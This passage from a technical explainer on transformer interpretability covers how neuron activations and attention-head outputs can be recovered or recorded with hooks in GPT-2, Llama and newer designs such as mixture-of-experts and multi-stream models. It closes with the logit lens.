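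| Neurons that may be active, out of 3,072 | Activations never negative | Activations of either sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery works for most activation vectors | 280 (9.1%) | 205 (6.7%) |
| Recovery works for every activation vector | 67 (2.2%) | 50 (1.6%) |

Knowing that the activations can't be negative rules out many false solutions. Llama 3.1 8B has slightly more equations per unknown (0.286), so its limits would be a little higher.

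Some models come close to these limits. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative inputs to zero and squares the rest. In Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 92.7% of the neuron activations were exactly zero on average, which leaves 7.3% active. That is below the 9.1% limit for an MLP four times as wide as the stream, but just above the limit for one five times as wide, which is roughly 6.5% when interpolated from Donoho and Tanner's values. The second model, a small GPT that Zhu and colleagues trained, ended with about 82% zeros, so about 18% of its neurons were active, well above both limits.

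Even the favourable case depends on assumptions that may not hold in a trained model. Donoho and Tanner's limits are for random matrices, and trained weight matrices are not random. If two neurons have nearly parallel output columns, it is hard to tell which was active. "Most activation vectors" also means most vectors with randomly placed nonzero entries, but neurons in a real model tend to be active in related groups. The 7.3% is an average over layers and tokens, so some tokens will have far more active neurons.

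*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves a stronger result, that a sparse enough non-negative vector can be the only non-negative solution. This result is unlikely to apply to an MLP, because the proof covers certain matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, and an MLP's output matrix has many negative entries. With negative entries, some group of neurons can usually cancel out completely. Raising the activations of the whole group together would then leave the MLP output unchanged, so the solution would not be unique. Linear programming can still find the smallest solution.

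Activations are even harder to work out in most current models, which use gated MLPs. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used gated MLP and lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that have it. Gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, which lowers the limit in the table from 280 active neurons to 205. In the toy layer, allowing negative activations means that $t$ can be any number, so even (3, 3, −2) could have produced (1, 1).

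The larger problem is that gated models have hardly any exact zeros. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found that many of the smallest activations can be set to zero with little loss in accuracy. They defined a model's "critical sparsity" as the highest share of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its original accuracy on a set of standard tasks. Among the vectors inside the MLP, critical sparsity was highest for the neuron activations, and it was generally higher in larger models.

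This kind of sparsity helps speed up a model but is much less useful for recovering its activations. The small values still add to the MLP output when the model runs normally. Thousands of them together act as noise in the equations, so recovery methods could at best identify the strongest neurons and estimate their values.

Sparse recovery also needs the MLP output on its own. Getting that output normally requires the mid-layer state, and anyone who has that state and the weights can compute the activations directly. Sparse recovery would therefore be worth trying only in unusual cases, such as when someone had saved only the MLP outputs.

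### Attention heads are easier to recover

For attention heads, the same count often comes out even. Each head mixes the value vectors from different positions into one small inner vector, and $W_O$ turns this into the head output. In GPT-2 small there are 12 inner vectors of 64 numbers each, or 768 numbers in total, and the attention output also has 768. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 inner vectors of 128 numbers, and both totals are 4,096. The full matrix $W_O$ is therefore square in both models. If it is also invertible, the attention output alone determines every head's inner vector, and multiplying each one by its block of $W_O$ gives the separate head outputs. (In GPT-2 one must first subtract the bias.)

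Suppose a toy layer has two heads whose inner vectors are single numbers, and $W_O$ has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the attention output is (3, 1), the inner values must be 2 and 1, because no other pair gives that sum. The MLP example, by contrast, had infinitely many answers because it had three columns in two dimensions.

In practice, the calculation can be fragile when $W_O$ is only just invertible. If its columns are (1, 1) and (1, 0.99), inner values of 1 and 1 produce (2, 1.99). Rounding this to (2, 2) and inverting gives 2 and 0, so a rounding error of 0.01 doubles one head's value and reduces the other's to zero.

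Real models show signs of the same weakness. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured how much different kinds of activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are called singular values. In the attention outputs, only 74.7% of the singular values were more than 1% of the largest one, compared with 100% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The study traced much of the attention outputs' narrower spread to $W_O$, which squeezes the heads' inner vectors into fewer dimensions. Recovering those vectors means magnifying whatever is left in the weak directions, including rounding errors. At the 16-bit precision that many models use, some of the recovered values could be mostly noise.

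The shape of $W_O$ also varies between models. In Qwen3-0.6B, 16 heads of width 128 output 2,048 numbers in total, which $W_O$ maps to a stream with only 1,024 coordinates. $W_O$ therefore can't be inverted, and the attention output leaves at least 1,024 dimensions of the head outputs undetermined.

Even a perfect inversion gives only the inner vectors, not the attention weights. An inner value of 1 could come from two tokens with values of 2 and 0 and equal attention weights, or from two tokens that both have a value of 1, whatever their attention weights. Finding out which tokens a head drew on requires the hidden states at all the earlier positions. With those states and the model's weights, one can run the layer forwards to get the head outputs and attention weights without inverting anything.

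## How are neurons and attention heads recorded directly?

Researchers record neurons and attention heads with forward hooks, which Hugging Face's library now also uses to collect hidden states. A forward hook is a function attached to one module of a model (a named part, such as a layer, an MLP or a single matrix). PyTorch, the software underneath most open models, calls the function every time it runs the module.

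An ordinary hook runs after the module finishes and receives its input and output, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. A pre-hook runs just before the module starts and receives only the input, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*. Researchers switch off a neuron or a head by using hooks to change these values, but to record the values they only need to copy them.

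The right place to record neurons is the input to the MLP's output matrix. In GPT-2, the output of the nonlinearity works equally well. In Llama it doesn't, because the nonlinearity acts only on the gate, and the code then multiplies the result by the up projection. Lloyd pointed out in a forum comment that this product is not the output of any module, so a hook can reach it only as the input to the next matrix, which is a module. A faster version of the same model that merges these steps could leave nothing to hook.

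Heads are recorded at the input of the attention output matrix $W_O$, where the code has joined their inner vectors end to end, as Modular's *Multi-head attention* describes for GPT-2. In both models the joined vector is as wide as the residual stream, so it's easy to mistake for a hidden state. In GPT-2, its first 64 numbers belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on.

This code records both quantities in GPT-2's sixth layer, for the six-token sentence used earlier:

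```python
saved = {}

def save_as(name):
    def hook(module, args):
        saved[name] = args[0].detach()
    return hook

block = model.transformer.h[5]
handles = [
    block.mlp.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_as("neurons")),
    block.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_as("heads")),
]
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**inputs)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

saved["neurons"].shape                      # (1, 6, 3072)
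z = saved["heads"].reshape(1, 6, 12, 64)    # 64 numbers per head
```

Hooks can fail to record activations in two ways without raising an error. PyTorch skips a module's hooks when code calls its `forward()` method directly instead of calling the module, as TransformerLens' *transformer lens.components* notes. When `generate()` writes new text, the hook runs once per step, so the code above would keep only the last step's tensor. Appending each tensor to a list avoids this.

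### Names in current software

The libraries TransformerLens and nnsight save researchers from writing hooks by hand. TransformerLens places "hook points" throughout a model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes each one as a module that has a fixed name and passes its input through unchanged. The function `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the recorded values under those names. With nnsight, the user opens a `model.trace(...)` block, refers to a module's input or output in ordinary Python, and marks the values to keep with `.save()`.

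The names for the sixth layer are:

| Software | Neurons | Heads, before $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in PyTorch | input of `transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj` | input of `transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj` |
| Llama in PyTorch | input of `model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj` | input of `model.layers[5].self_attn.o_proj` |
| TransformerLens, older names | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_post` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` |
| TransformerLens 3, newer names | `blocks.5.mlp.out.hook_in` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` |
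| nnsight with GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj.input` | `model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input` |
| nnsight with Llama | `model.model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj.input` | `model.model.layers[5].self_attn.o_proj.input` |

In GPT-2, the attention and MLP output matrices are both named `c_proj`, so a script that selects modules by that name alone records neurons and heads together. In nnsight, the lines inside the tracing block should access modules in the order the model runs them, with a layer's attention before its MLP. Code written for early versions of nnsight often uses `.input[0][0]` where `.input` is now enough.

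Until April 2026, TransformerLens contained its own reimplementation of every model. The new version instead wraps the Hugging Face model in an object called TransformerBridge (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The old loading method still works, but its hook points don't always behave like the new ones. In Llama and other gated models, the hook for neurons works only in "compatibility mode" with processed weights (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*). Otherwise the library runs the whole MLP as a single step and records only its input and output. A PyTorch pre-hook on `down_proj` avoids this problem.

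The TransformerLens manual also gives two conflicting locations for the mid-layer state. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* places it at the output of the attention module, while *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* places it at the input of the second normalisation. The second is correct for GPT-2 and Llama, because the attention module returns only the vector that the layer will add to the stream, and the normalisation reads the stream after that addition.

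### Checking a recording

A recording of one layer's neurons can be checked against the MLP output, which an ordinary forward hook on the whole MLP captures. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its output column, adding up the results and then adding the bias, if there is one, should equal that output.

Someone who records Llama's gate values instead of the product of the gate and the up-projection gets 14,336 plausible numbers per token, but the sum of the neurons' output vectors weighted by those numbers doesn't match the MLP's output. A wrong set of activations could in principle pass this check, because many sets give the same MLP output, but a programming mistake is very unlikely to produce one of them.

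In code, the check for each model is one line:

```python
mlp_out = neurons @ mlp.c_proj.weight + mlp.c_proj.bias   # GPT-2
mlp_out = neurons @ mlp.down_proj.weight.T                # Llama
```

The `.T` transposes the matrix, because Hugging Face stores GPT-2's matrices in the opposite orientation from Llama's. Using the wrong orientation for an MLP matrix causes an error because the dimensions don't match. The attention output matrix is square in both models, so the same mistake there raises no error but gives wrong head outputs. Comparing the sum of the head outputs with the recorded attention output reveals the mistake.

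The second check covers the whole model: the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to layer $k$ should equal `hidden_states[k]`. If a mismatch begins at one layer, a recording there is missing or misnumbered. The last entry needs a different comparison because the library normalises it. A pre-hook on the final normalisation (`transformer.ln_f` in GPT-2, `model.norm` in Llama) captures the full sum before that step.

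If the sum uses individual heads and neurons instead of sublayer outputs, it must also include the output biases. GPT-2 small has 24 of these, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists a function, `accumulated_bias`, that sums them up to a chosen layer. Llama has no such biases, so code written for Llama may leave them out and give the wrong sum on GPT-2.

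Both checks work best in 32-bit precision. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, and the model rounds the stream after every addition, so a separately computed sum will diverge from the recorded stream even when the recording is correct.

Correctly recorded values can also differ from the original model's because the library has changed the weights. According to its migration guide, TransformerLens used to "centre" the weights that write to the stream, which subtracts the mean from each vector they write. In the first toy layer, the MLP output of (0, 3) would become (−1.5, 1.5). GPT-2's predictions stay the same, because layer normalisation removes the mean, but the stream no longer matches Hugging Face's hidden states. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode, which centres them by default.

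### When has a neuron "fired"?

A biological neuron either sends a spike or doesn't. An MLP neuron just has a number, so someone has to decide what counts as firing. ReLU offers an obvious threshold, because a neuron at exactly zero adds nothing to the stream. Other nonlinearities have no such clean boundary:

| Type of neuron | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.75 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.75 | −0.17 |
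| GELU | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| GELU | 3 | 3.00 |
| SwiGLU | gate 4, up −3 | −11.8 |
| SwiGLU | gate −1, up −20 | 5.4 |

Counting every positive activation as "fired" would include the GELU neuron at 0.05 but leave out the one at −0.17, which adds more to the stream. The rule is worse for gated neurons because it leaves out the one at −11.8, the largest activation in the table by absolute value. The negative gate in the last row suggests that the neuron is switched off, but its activation is large because the up projection is large. A study that reports how many neurons fired should give its threshold and say whether it used absolute values.

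A threshold on activations also treats all neurons as if they had the same scale. A neuron with a small activation and a long output column can change the stream more than one with a large activation and a short column. The size of the neuron's write takes both into account:

$$\text{write}_j = |n_j| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert$$

Here $n_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the length of its output column. In the same toy layer, the first neuron's column is (0.5, 1), with length 1.12, and the third neuron's is (−0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. Suppose the first neuron has an activation of 2 and the third has 3. The third neuron has the larger activation, but the first makes the larger write, because 2 × 1.12 ≈ 2.24 and 3 × 0.71 ≈ 2.12.

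The arbitrary scaling of weights described earlier changes a ReLU neuron's activation but not the size of its write. Centring reduces the write size for any column whose mean isn't zero, because it shortens that column. The two versions of TransformerLens may therefore give different write sizes for GPT-2.

Even a large write may have little effect on the model's answer, because another neuron can write in the opposite direction and a later layer may not use either write. The dot product of a neuron's write with a token's column of the unembedding matrix measures the neuron's direct contribution to that token. Arora and colleagues also include indirect effects. They multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a gradient that estimates how much the model's preference for one answer over another depends on that activation. Ranking neurons by activation, by write and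 by effect on the answer can give different results, and none of these rankings shows whether a person could understand what a neuron responds to.

### Head outputs and attention weights

The recorded vector for a head, usually called $z$, is its inner vector, not yet the head output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), a study of what GPT-2's heads do, warns readers not to confuse $z$ with the final output of the attention layer. The missing step is to multiply each head's $z$ by its own block of $W_O$. For head 3 this is:

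```python
head_3 = z[:, :, 3] @ attn.c_proj.weight[192:256]       # GPT-2
head_3 = z[:, :, 3] @ attn.o_proj.weight[:, 384:512].T  # Llama
```

The numbers in brackets select the head's block, which starts at 3 × 64 = 192 in GPT-2 and at 3 × 128 = 384 in Llama. The result is one vector of d_model numbers per token. Adding the results for all the heads, plus the bias, gives the attention output.

GPT-2 adds a bias to its value vectors. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output on every text. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens moves that vector into the layer's shared bias. Its head outputs therefore differ from those computed here by a constant, but the sum over the layer, including the shared bias, is the same apart from centring.

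TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) calls the attention weights the "pattern" and the head outputs the "result". The pattern has one number for each pair of positions, and the result has one vector for each position. Two heads can have the same pattern and opposite results. Suppose both put all their weight on one earlier token, whose normalised state is (2, 0). If $W_O W_V$ leaves vectors unchanged in the first head and reverses their sign in the second, the first head writes (2, 0) and the second writes (−2, 0). A plot of the attention weights would look the same for both heads, and the hidden state would not change because their outputs cancel.

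### Heads that write against each other

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object, and the researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

At the last position, three "name mover" heads attend mainly to "Mary" and write in a direction that raises its logit. Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to "Mary" but write in the opposite direction, which lowers its logit. The attention weights of the two groups look much alike, so only the head outputs show whether a head raises or lowers the logit.

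The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the negative name movers are 10.7 and 11.10, with layers and heads counted from zero. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same layer, so the difference between `hidden_states[10]` and `hidden_states[11]` combines their outputs with those of the other ten heads and the MLP. If head 10.0 raised Mary's lead over John by 2 and head 10.7 lowered it by 1.5 (invented numbers), together they would raise it by 0.5, the same as a single weak head with nothing opposing it.

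Subtracting the unembedding column for "John" from the one for "Mary" gives a direction, and the dot product of each head's output with that direction shows how much the head raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John". The TransformerLens function `logit_attrs` does this calculation and also applies the scale of the final normalisation. The result covers only the head's direct effect on the answer, not its effect through later layers. When a head is switched off to measure its full effect, other heads can partly compensate, which complicates the measurement.

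The circuit describes one small model from 2019 on one kind of sentence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that prediction. This account explained about 77% of the head's effect. The head therefore seems to lower the prediction of "Mary" as part of a general check on repeating words, not through a special mechanism for names.

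*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, so a label like "name mover" describes what a head does on one task. The study analysed all of a layer's $z$ vectors together, because a feature might be spread over several heads. More recent methods often look for circuits in smaller units than heads, as Arora and colleagues do with MLP neurons, but neurons in the same layer can still cancel each other, as heads can.

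### Storage

For Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes per number, the storage costs are:

| Quantity, all layers | Numbers per token | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 135,168 | 0.27 MB | 270 GB |
| Mid-layer states | 131,072 | 0.26 MB | 262 GB |
| Neuron activations | 458,752 | 0.92 MB | 918 GB |
| Heads' inner vectors ($z$) | 131,072 | 0.26 MB | 262 GB |
| Separate head outputs | 4,194,304 | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |

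There is little reason to save the separate head outputs, because the inner vectors contain the same information in a thirty-second of the space, and anyone with the model can compute the outputs later by multiplying these vectors by $W_O$. The table omits attention weights because the storage they need per token grows with the length of the text.

Saving only the strongest neurons takes much less storage. Keeping the 100 largest writes in each of Llama's 32 layers means saving 3,200 neurons per token. With two bytes for each activation and two for the neuron's number, that is 12.8 kilobytes, about a seventieth of the full record. The saved writes no longer add up to the MLP output, so it makes sense to run the first check on the full activations and to save the size of the omitted part. If a study needs only a summary, such as each neuron's largest activation over a million tokens, the hook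 can update that summary as the model runs without storing every token's activations.

By default, `run_with_cache` in TransformerLens stores the activations from every hook point that ran, which can fill a GPU's memory on a long text. The `names_filter` option limits the cache to selected activations. nnsight can also run a trace on remote servers for people who can't host a large model themselves.

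If the weights are still available, the smallest record is the text, which takes a few bytes per token. Running another forward pass with hooks attached gives every quantity in the table, up to rounding.

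## Which model designs change this picture?

The equations so far describe GPT-2 and Llama. In both, attention runs before the MLP, normalisation applies only to a sublayer's input, the model computes every neuron for every token, and there is one residual stream. Other well-known models differ on each of these points. Code written for Llama often still runs on those models, but its results can mean something different.

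### Attention and MLP in parallel

GPT-J and the Pythia models, both from the research group EleutherAI, run the two sublayers side by side:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h + W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}\,\hat{x}_i)$$

In GPT-J and Pythia, the MLP reads the layer's input, $x_i$, whereas GPT-2's MLP reads the mid-layer state. GPT-J gives the attention and MLP sublayers the same normalised copy of $x_i$, while Pythia normalises $x_i$ separately for each. MaxText, a library for training models, has a decoder layer that adds the attention and MLP outputs, then adds their sum to the layer's input. In such code, the stream never holds a layer's attention output without its MLP output. One could still calculate a "mid-layer state", but no part of the model would read it.

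In a parallel layer, the running sum still holds, and the neurons are much easier to compute because they depend only on the hidden state at their own position. Feeding a hidden state straight into the MLP (after normalisation) therefore works for GPT-J, although it fails for GPT-2. If the toy layer were parallel, the shortcut's answer of (1, 1, 0) would be right, whatever the first token's state. Someone who saved only the last token's hidden states can compute that token's neurons in every layer.

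The same hidden states also make it possible to separate the attention and MLP contributions. Histories A, B and C all changed the stream by (1, 1). In a parallel layer, their entering states of (1, 2), (0, −1) and (−1, −1) give MLP outputs of (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting these from the change leaves attention outputs of (0, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). This method fails at the last layer, where the library returns only the normalised state.

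The drawback of the parallel layout is that only neurons in later layers can respond to what a layer's attention adds. In Hugging Face's code for Pythia, the `use_parallel_residual` setting selects this layout, so it's worth checking the configuration before choosing a method.

### Normalising what a sublayer writes

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output, so its sublayers read the stream at its original scale. In both families the MLP step becomes

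$$y_i = W_{down}\,n_i \qquad\qquad x_i' = m_i + g \odot \frac{y_i}{\mathrm{rms}(y_i)}$$

where $g$ is a vector of learned weights and rms is the root mean square. Attention outputs go through the same kind of step.

The hidden state is still an exact running sum if the normalised outputs are the ones added. The MLP's part still splits into one vector per neuron, but every vector is now divided by the same number, $\mathrm{rms}(y_i)$, which depends on all the neurons together. In the first toy layer, the first neuron wrote (1, 2) and the third wrote (−1, 1), for a total of (0, 3). That total has a root mean square of 2.12, so with normalisation weights of 1 the two writes shrink to (0.47, 0.94) and (−0.47, 0.47). If the third neuron were at zero, the total would be (1, 2) and the divisor 1.58, so the first neuron would write (0.63, 1.26) even though its activation is 2 in both cases.

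This makes raw activations harder to compare between tokens. If every activation were a hundredth of its value, the MLP would still add the same vector, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A threshold such as "fired above 0.1" can then miss neurons that determine the whole output. The size of a neuron's write needs to include both factors:

$$\text{write}_j = \frac{|n_j| \cdot \lVert g \odot w_j \rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(y)}$$

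Within one layer and token, the divisor is the same for every neuron, so it does not affect their ranking. It matters when comparing tokens or layers, and when predicting the effect of switching off a neuron, because that changes the divisor and therefore what the other neurons write.

Forward recomputation still works if it includes the extra step. The backward route also loses the length of the output. For attention, inverting $W_O$ now gives the heads' inner vectors only up to a common factor. In the earlier example with inner values of 2 and 1, this would show only that the first was twice the second.

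The module name `post_attention_layernorm` refers to different operations in different models. In Hugging Face's Llama code, it normalises the MLP's input, after the attention output has been added to the residual stream. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, it normalises the attention output before that addition. Gemma's code also stores each learned weight minus one, so a manual calculation has to add the one back.

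### Mixture of experts

Many of the largest current models replace the MLP in most layers with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of smaller MLPs of which each token uses only a few. A router, usually a small matrix, scores the experts from the normalised mid-layer state. The layer then runs only the chosen set $E_i$:

$$x_i' = m_i + s_i + \sum_{e \in E_i} r_i^e \, W_{down}^e \, n_i^e$$

Here $r_i^e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$, and $s_i$ is the output of a shared expert, which runs on every token. Models without a shared expert have no $s_i$ term.

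Tencent's Hy3-preview is one example. Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026) lists a default configuration similar to the released model's, with 192 routed experts per layer, each 1,536 wide, and 8 used per token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has more experts, and wider ones, but uses fewer per token, according to Hugging Face's manual page *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Per layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
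|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Routed experts | none | 192 | 256 |
| Neurons per routed expert | – | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts used per token | – | 8 | 6 |
| Neurons, without shared expert | 14,336 | 294,912 | 524,288 |
| Of these, computed per token | 14,336 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Share computed | 100% | 4.2% | 2.3% |

Hy3-preview's first layer is an exception, with an ordinary MLP of 13,312 neurons. V4-Flash's shared expert adds another 2,048 neurons, bringing the number computed per token to 14,336, the same as in Llama 3.1 8B.

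The remaining neurons have no activation for that token. Recording them as zero gives the right MLP output but distorts statistics such as averages. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each routed expert in V4-Flash receives about 23,400 of every million tokens. A neuron that averages 2 on those tokens would appear to average about 0.05 over the whole text. The router's weight also matters when comparing neurons in different experts. If their output columns have equal length, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a router weight of 0.1 adds less to the residual stream than one with an activation of 1 and a router weight of 0.5.

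In a mixture-of-experts model, the returned hidden states keep their usual shape and do not list the chosen experts. Rerunning the layer from its input recovers both the experts and their neurons, but rounding is a bigger risk than in a dense model. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, which in Hy3-preview swaps 1,536 neurons for another set. Recording the chosen experts during the original run is safer.

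With `output_router_logits=True`, Hugging Face returns a tensor of router scores per layer, with one score for each routed expert at each position. The eight experts with the highest scores may not be the eight that ran, because Hy3-preview's router also uses a learned bias for each expert to even out the load. The first layer has no router, so the first tensor probably belongs to the second layer.

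In DeepSeek-V4's first few layers (three by default), a fixed table assigns experts to each token ID, and the hidden state affects only how much weight each expert gets. The token ID alone therefore determines which neurons the model computes in these layers, but rerunning the layers requires the token IDs as well as the hidden states and model weights.

Mixture-of-experts routing leaves most neurons out, but we still can't work out the activations of the rest from the hidden state. There are about 370 billion ways to choose 6 experts from 256, and even someone who knew the right six would have 14,336 unknown activations and only 4,096 equations.

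V4 also limits the activations of its routed neurons. The code caps the gate's input at 10 and limits the up projection to between −10 and 10, so no activation can exceed 100 in absolute value. The SwiGLU neuron from the earlier table with a gate of −1 and an up value of −20 would have an activation of 2.7 instead of 5.4. A recomputation that omits these limits gives wrong activations for neurons whose inputs exceed them.

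Hooks also need adjusting, because Hugging Face's code for V4 keeps the weights of all routed experts in shared arrays, and there may be no separate `down_proj` module for each expert. One option is to replace the whole expert layer with a version that saves its activations, using Hugging Face's function for registering substitute classes.

### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the residual stream itself. The model keeps several streams per token, and learned weights control how each sublayer reads from them, writes to them and mixes them. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), writes the update as

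$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $l$ counts sublayers, since the model applies the update once around attention and once around the MoE. With four streams, $X_l$ is a matrix of four rows and d_model columns. The row $A_l$ holds four weights that combine the streams into one vector for the sublayer $F_l$ to read. The column $C_l$ sets how much of the output goes to each stream, and the 4-by-4 matrix $B_l$ mixes the old streams. The model computes these 24 numbers afresh for every token and sublayer. Fixing $A$, $B$ and $C$ at 1 with a single stream gives back the ordinary update.

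For example, if two streams are (2, 0) and (0, 4) and $A$ = (0.5, 0.5), the sublayer's input is (1, 2). If the sublayer is the MLP from the toy layer with histories A to C, its neuron activations are (1, 1, 0) and its output is (1, 1). If $B$ keeps three quarters of each stream and adds a quarter of the other, the mixed streams are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3). With entries of 1 and 0.5 in $C$, the new streams are (2.5, 2) and (1, 3.5). The first stream has changed by (0.5, 2), although the MLP's output was (1, 1). Subtracting consecutive states no longer gives the sum of the sublayers' outputs, because part of the change comes from mixing.

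Writing $f_l$ for the output of sublayer $l$, the update unrolls to

$$X_L = B_{L-1}\cdots B_0\,X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} B_{L-1}\cdots B_{l+1}\,C_l\,f_l$$

Each earlier output now has its own weight in each stream, and that weight depends on every mixing matrix applied since the output was written. *Depth Memory* (2026) interprets the streams as an associative memory, with $C_l$ as the key under which a sublayer stores its output and $A_l$ as the query that a later sublayer uses to read it.

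Unconstrained mixing makes training unstable, according to *mHC* (2025), the DeepSeek paper that introduced "manifold-constrained" hyper-connections. If $B_l$ magnified the streams by 10% at each of V4-Flash's 86 sublayers, they would end up about 3,600 times larger. DeepSeek prevents this by making $B_l$ doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are never negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix can't make the streams larger overall.

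The constraint also makes the columns of $B_l$ sum to 1, so mixing doesn't change the total of the streams. In the example, the total goes from (2, 4) to (3.5, 5.5), a rise of 1.5 times the MLP output. The total is therefore a running sum to which each sublayer adds its output, multiplied by the sum of the entries in $C_l$. In V4 the columns sum to 1 only approximately, because the procedure that constrains $B_l$ stops after 20 rounds and ends by correcting the rows. The sublayers read weighted combinations of the streams, so the total alone is not enough to recompute the neuron activations.

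DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in 2026 with four streams each. According to Raschka, who writes about model architectures, the later V4.1-Flash also has four, but each of its sublayers reads the streams with weights that the previous sublayer computed. All three models combine the streams into one vector before the final normalisation. vLLM, a library for serving models, has a similar merging step in its code for a model called Hy V4.

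The hidden states returned for these models depend on the library. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* page lists the standard shape for `hidden_states`, (batch, sequence, d_model), but also says that the streams stay separate throughout each block, in a tensor of shape (batch, sequence, 4, d_model). Since the library collects the output of each block, the layer entries should have the four-stream shape. The last entry should have the standard shape, because the model has merged the streams by then. SemanticDiff's *Add DeepSeek V4*, a copy of the developers' notes, mentions a special version of the hidden-state test for this model, which is consistent with a non-standard shape but doesn't confirm it. Printing the shape of each entry shows what an installed version returns.

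vLLM instead joins the four streams end to end in one of its internal buffers, which gives 16,384 numbers per token for V4-Flash. Code that treats this as a single residual stream would mistake four versions of each coordinate for four unrelated coordinates.

NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* describes a fallback, used when a specialised routine is missing, in which the sublayer reads the average of the four streams and adds its output equally to each. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding, so they stay identical and act as one ordinary stream. Hidden states from such a run would differ from those of the model that DeepSeek trained.

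Computing neuron activations by rerunning a layer requires all four streams at every relevant position. Their average isn't enough, because the weights in $A_l$ are generally unequal. Saving the four-stream states of V4-Flash takes 1.4 megabytes per token at two bytes per number, about five times as much as for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. The logit lens, for instance, needs one vector to multiply by the unembedding. V4's merging step can produce one, but DeepSeek trained that step on the streams after the last block, so it may give misleading results when applied after earlier blocks. Researchers have only begun to study how trained models divide information between the streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*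 (2026) gives different streams different training objectives, whereas the usual method trains them all towards the same objective. A stream in V4 therefore has no assigned role, and a label such as "the syntax stream" would need evidence.

Attention Residuals, another recent design, change the connections across depth instead. Raschka describes them as learned attention weights over earlier sublayer outputs for the same token. A simplified version of what sublayer $l$ reads is

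$$u_l = \sum_{k<l} \alpha_{l,k}\,f_k$$

where $f_0$ is the embedding and $\alpha_{l,k}$ is the weight that sublayer $l$ gives to output $k$. With outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 2), one sublayer might weight them equally and read (0.5, 1), while the next might give the first a weight of 0.9 and read mostly that. The difference between the two inputs is then partly a change of weights, so it doesn't show what the sublayer in between wrote.

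## What information can be read from a hidden state?

Researchers can extract from a hidden state a provisional guess at the next token, facts about the text such as its language, and sometimes a word for something the model has inferred but not written. They can also recover the exact input text from all the hidden states of one layer taken together. Extracting any of this information requires a matrix or a second model, and the result depends partly on that matrix or model.

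### The logit lens (2020)

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^k) = W_U^\top\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^k)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model's real logits come from $x^k$ plus everything the later layers add, so using the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero.

In the earlier two-coordinate model, the state before the last layer was (6, 2) and the layer added (1, −1). Suppose the unembedding column for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "dog" is (0.8, 0.8). RMSNorm turns (6, 2) into (1.34, 0.45), which gives "cat" a logit of 1.34 and "dog" 1.43, so the lens's top token is "dog". After the last layer, the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2) and the logits are 1.4 for "cat" and 1.28 for "dog", so the model predicts "cat".

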